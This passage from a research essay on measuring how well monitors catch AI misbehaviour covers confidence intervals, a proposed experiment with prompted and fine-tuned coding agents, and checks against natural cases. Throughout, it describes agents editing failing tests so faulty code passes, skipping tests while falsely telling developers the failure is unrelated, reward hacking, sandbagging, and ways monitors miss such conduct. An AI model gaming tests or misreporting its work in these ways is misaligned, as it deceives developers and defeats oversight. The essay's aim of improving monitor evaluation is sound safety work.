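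Both intervals are still too optimistic. METR compared several monitors and reported the best, and the best score on about a hundred examples is probably partly luck. The examples also aren't independent, because OpenAI's o3 produced nearly half of the runs, and a model may repeat the same trick on similar tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for grouped examples. For equal groups of k examples, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). If the reward hacks came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would grow from 6.5 to about 11 points.

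When a monitor misses nothing, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero, which can't be right. A better upper bound is the miss rate m at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance. The probability of no misses in n examples is (1 − m)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives m ≈ 3/n. If a monitor catches all of 300 prompted backdoors, one can be 95% confident that its miss rate on such backdoors is below about 1%.

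This bound applies only to the kind of example tested. Suppose a tenth of the misbehaviour in deployment is of a kind the tester never tried. The monitor could miss all of it, so the overall miss rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Testing 3,000 backdoors instead of 300 would reduce the first term to about 0.1% and leave the second at 10%.

### A test that would separate the causes

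No comparison of prompted and trained misbehaviour so far has changed only the source of the misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues came closest with a control in which they prompted an ordinary model to keep a secret that they had trained into other models. The proposed design below extends that control.

The misbehaviour should happen naturally and be checkable by a script. A good candidate is a coding agent editing a failing test so that its faulty code passes, because the tester can restore the original test and rerun it.

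1. Instruct an open-weight model to do this, but only on tasks that involve payments. Its harmless runs on other tasks then have the same system prompt as its bad runs.
2. Train copies of the model to do the same thing under the same condition without the instruction, using at least three training methods. One method should use transcripts of natural misbehaviour, since organisms trained on prompted transcripts may inherit their bluntness.
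3. Run all the models on the same tasks. Run the original model too, without any instruction, to get benign runs on payments.
4. Run the trained models again with the instruction restored.
5. Report the catch rate and the false positive rate separately for each source.

Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the instructed model's bad runs and 60% of the trained models' bad runs. The harmless runs show how much of this gap comes from traces that are always present. If the monitor also flags 20% of the instructed model's harmless runs, and the same traces set it off equally often in the bad runs, then it catches (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 87.5% of the bad runs from other evidence. If it flags 5% of the trained models' harmless runs, the same calculation gives 58% for those models. The gap is still almost 30 points, so these traces explain hardly any of it.

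The rest must come from something that appears mainly in the bad runs. Remarks about the instruction are one possibility, and the tester can measure their effect by removing the reasoning and rerunning the monitor. To measure bluntness, people who don't know the source of each run could rate how obvious the edited test is. If prompted and trained runs with the same rating have the same catch rate, prompted misbehaviour is easier to catch because it is blunter, as the overestimation argument claims. If a gap remains, the runs with the instruction restored would help show whether the missing instruction or another effect of training is responsible.

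A test like this needs hundreds of examples. With 100 bad runs from each source and catch rates of 85% and 75%, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of 11 points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that size requires about 250 bad runs from each source. The number of organisms matters as well, because a thousand transcripts from one organism are weak evidence of how the monitor would do on another.

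The tester should also check that training hasn't damaged the models. Wang and colleagues suggest asking a classifier to tell an organism's ordinary reasoning from the original model's, where 50% accuracy means that it can't. They also reduce the damage by averaging the weights of the two models:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

A lower q preserves more of the original model but weakens the trained behaviour, so the tester has to find a value that keeps enough of both. All of this requires access to the weights, which for most frontier models only their developers have.

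### Natural cases as a check

The design still needs a score on natural misbehaviour, to show whether the prompted or the trained score is closer to it. Records of people using coding agents now offer far more material than the 103 natural examples of reward hacking in MALT. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions for places where the developer objected to what the agent had done, and produced 16,118 validated records of misalignment. Developers also object to clumsy or unwanted work, so presumably only some of these records would count as positive examples for a monitor.

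Labelling so many cases by hand is impractical, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 label what went wrong, why, how much damage it did and how it was resolved. Its labels were 82% accurate on average against a human-checked standard. That may be good enough for describing general patterns, but a tester who wants catch rates for each type of misbehaviour would put many cases under the wrong type. Accuracy is also hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the others. If 82% of cases had the same label, a model could reach 82% accuracy by giving every case that label.

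Some labels are much more reliable than others. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, had three people label each of 200 cases and compared the majority label with language models' verdicts. The models agreed well with people on concrete matters, such as whether an agent had read certain files or tampered with its environment. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking everything it did across a long log. Omissions are likely to be hard for the same reason, since someone has to read the whole transcript to establish that an agent never ran a required review, whereas a deleted test appears at one point in it.

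Even a careful human reader can't always tell whether an agent misbehaved. Suppose an agent skips a failing test and tells the developer that the failure has nothing to do with its changes. Without the rest of the code, the reader may not be able to tell whether that is true. If the developer then asks for the next feature, they may have accepted the shortcut or may not have read the message.

Collecting cases from complaints also misses whatever the developers didn't notice. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, note that studies that actively look for side effects, for example with checklists, report substantially more of them than studies with less focused methods. The equivalent for monitors would be to choose sessions at random and have people read them in full. When misbehaviour is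 rare, this requires a lot of reading. If 2% of sessions contained a serious case, reading 1,000 sessions would yield about 20 cases, and a catch rate of 80% measured on 20 cases has a margin of error of almost 18 percentage points.

An easier option is to measure what share of the cases developers complained about the monitor flags without seeing the complaint. This score probably overstates how much misbehaviour the monitor catches in deployment, because misbehaviour that a developer notices is likely to be easier for a monitor to detect too. But the tester can compare it with the monitor's scores on prompted and trained models for the same behaviour. If both of those scores are well above it, neither is a safe forecast of how the monitor will do in deployment.

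This kind of check works only for misbehaviour that is common enough to collect, which for now rules out severe sandbagging. If scores from fine-tuned models were closer to those from deployed models than scores from prompted models were, across several everyday kinds of misbehaviour, that would be some reason to prefer fine-tuned models for sabotage as well, although this would still be a large extrapolation.
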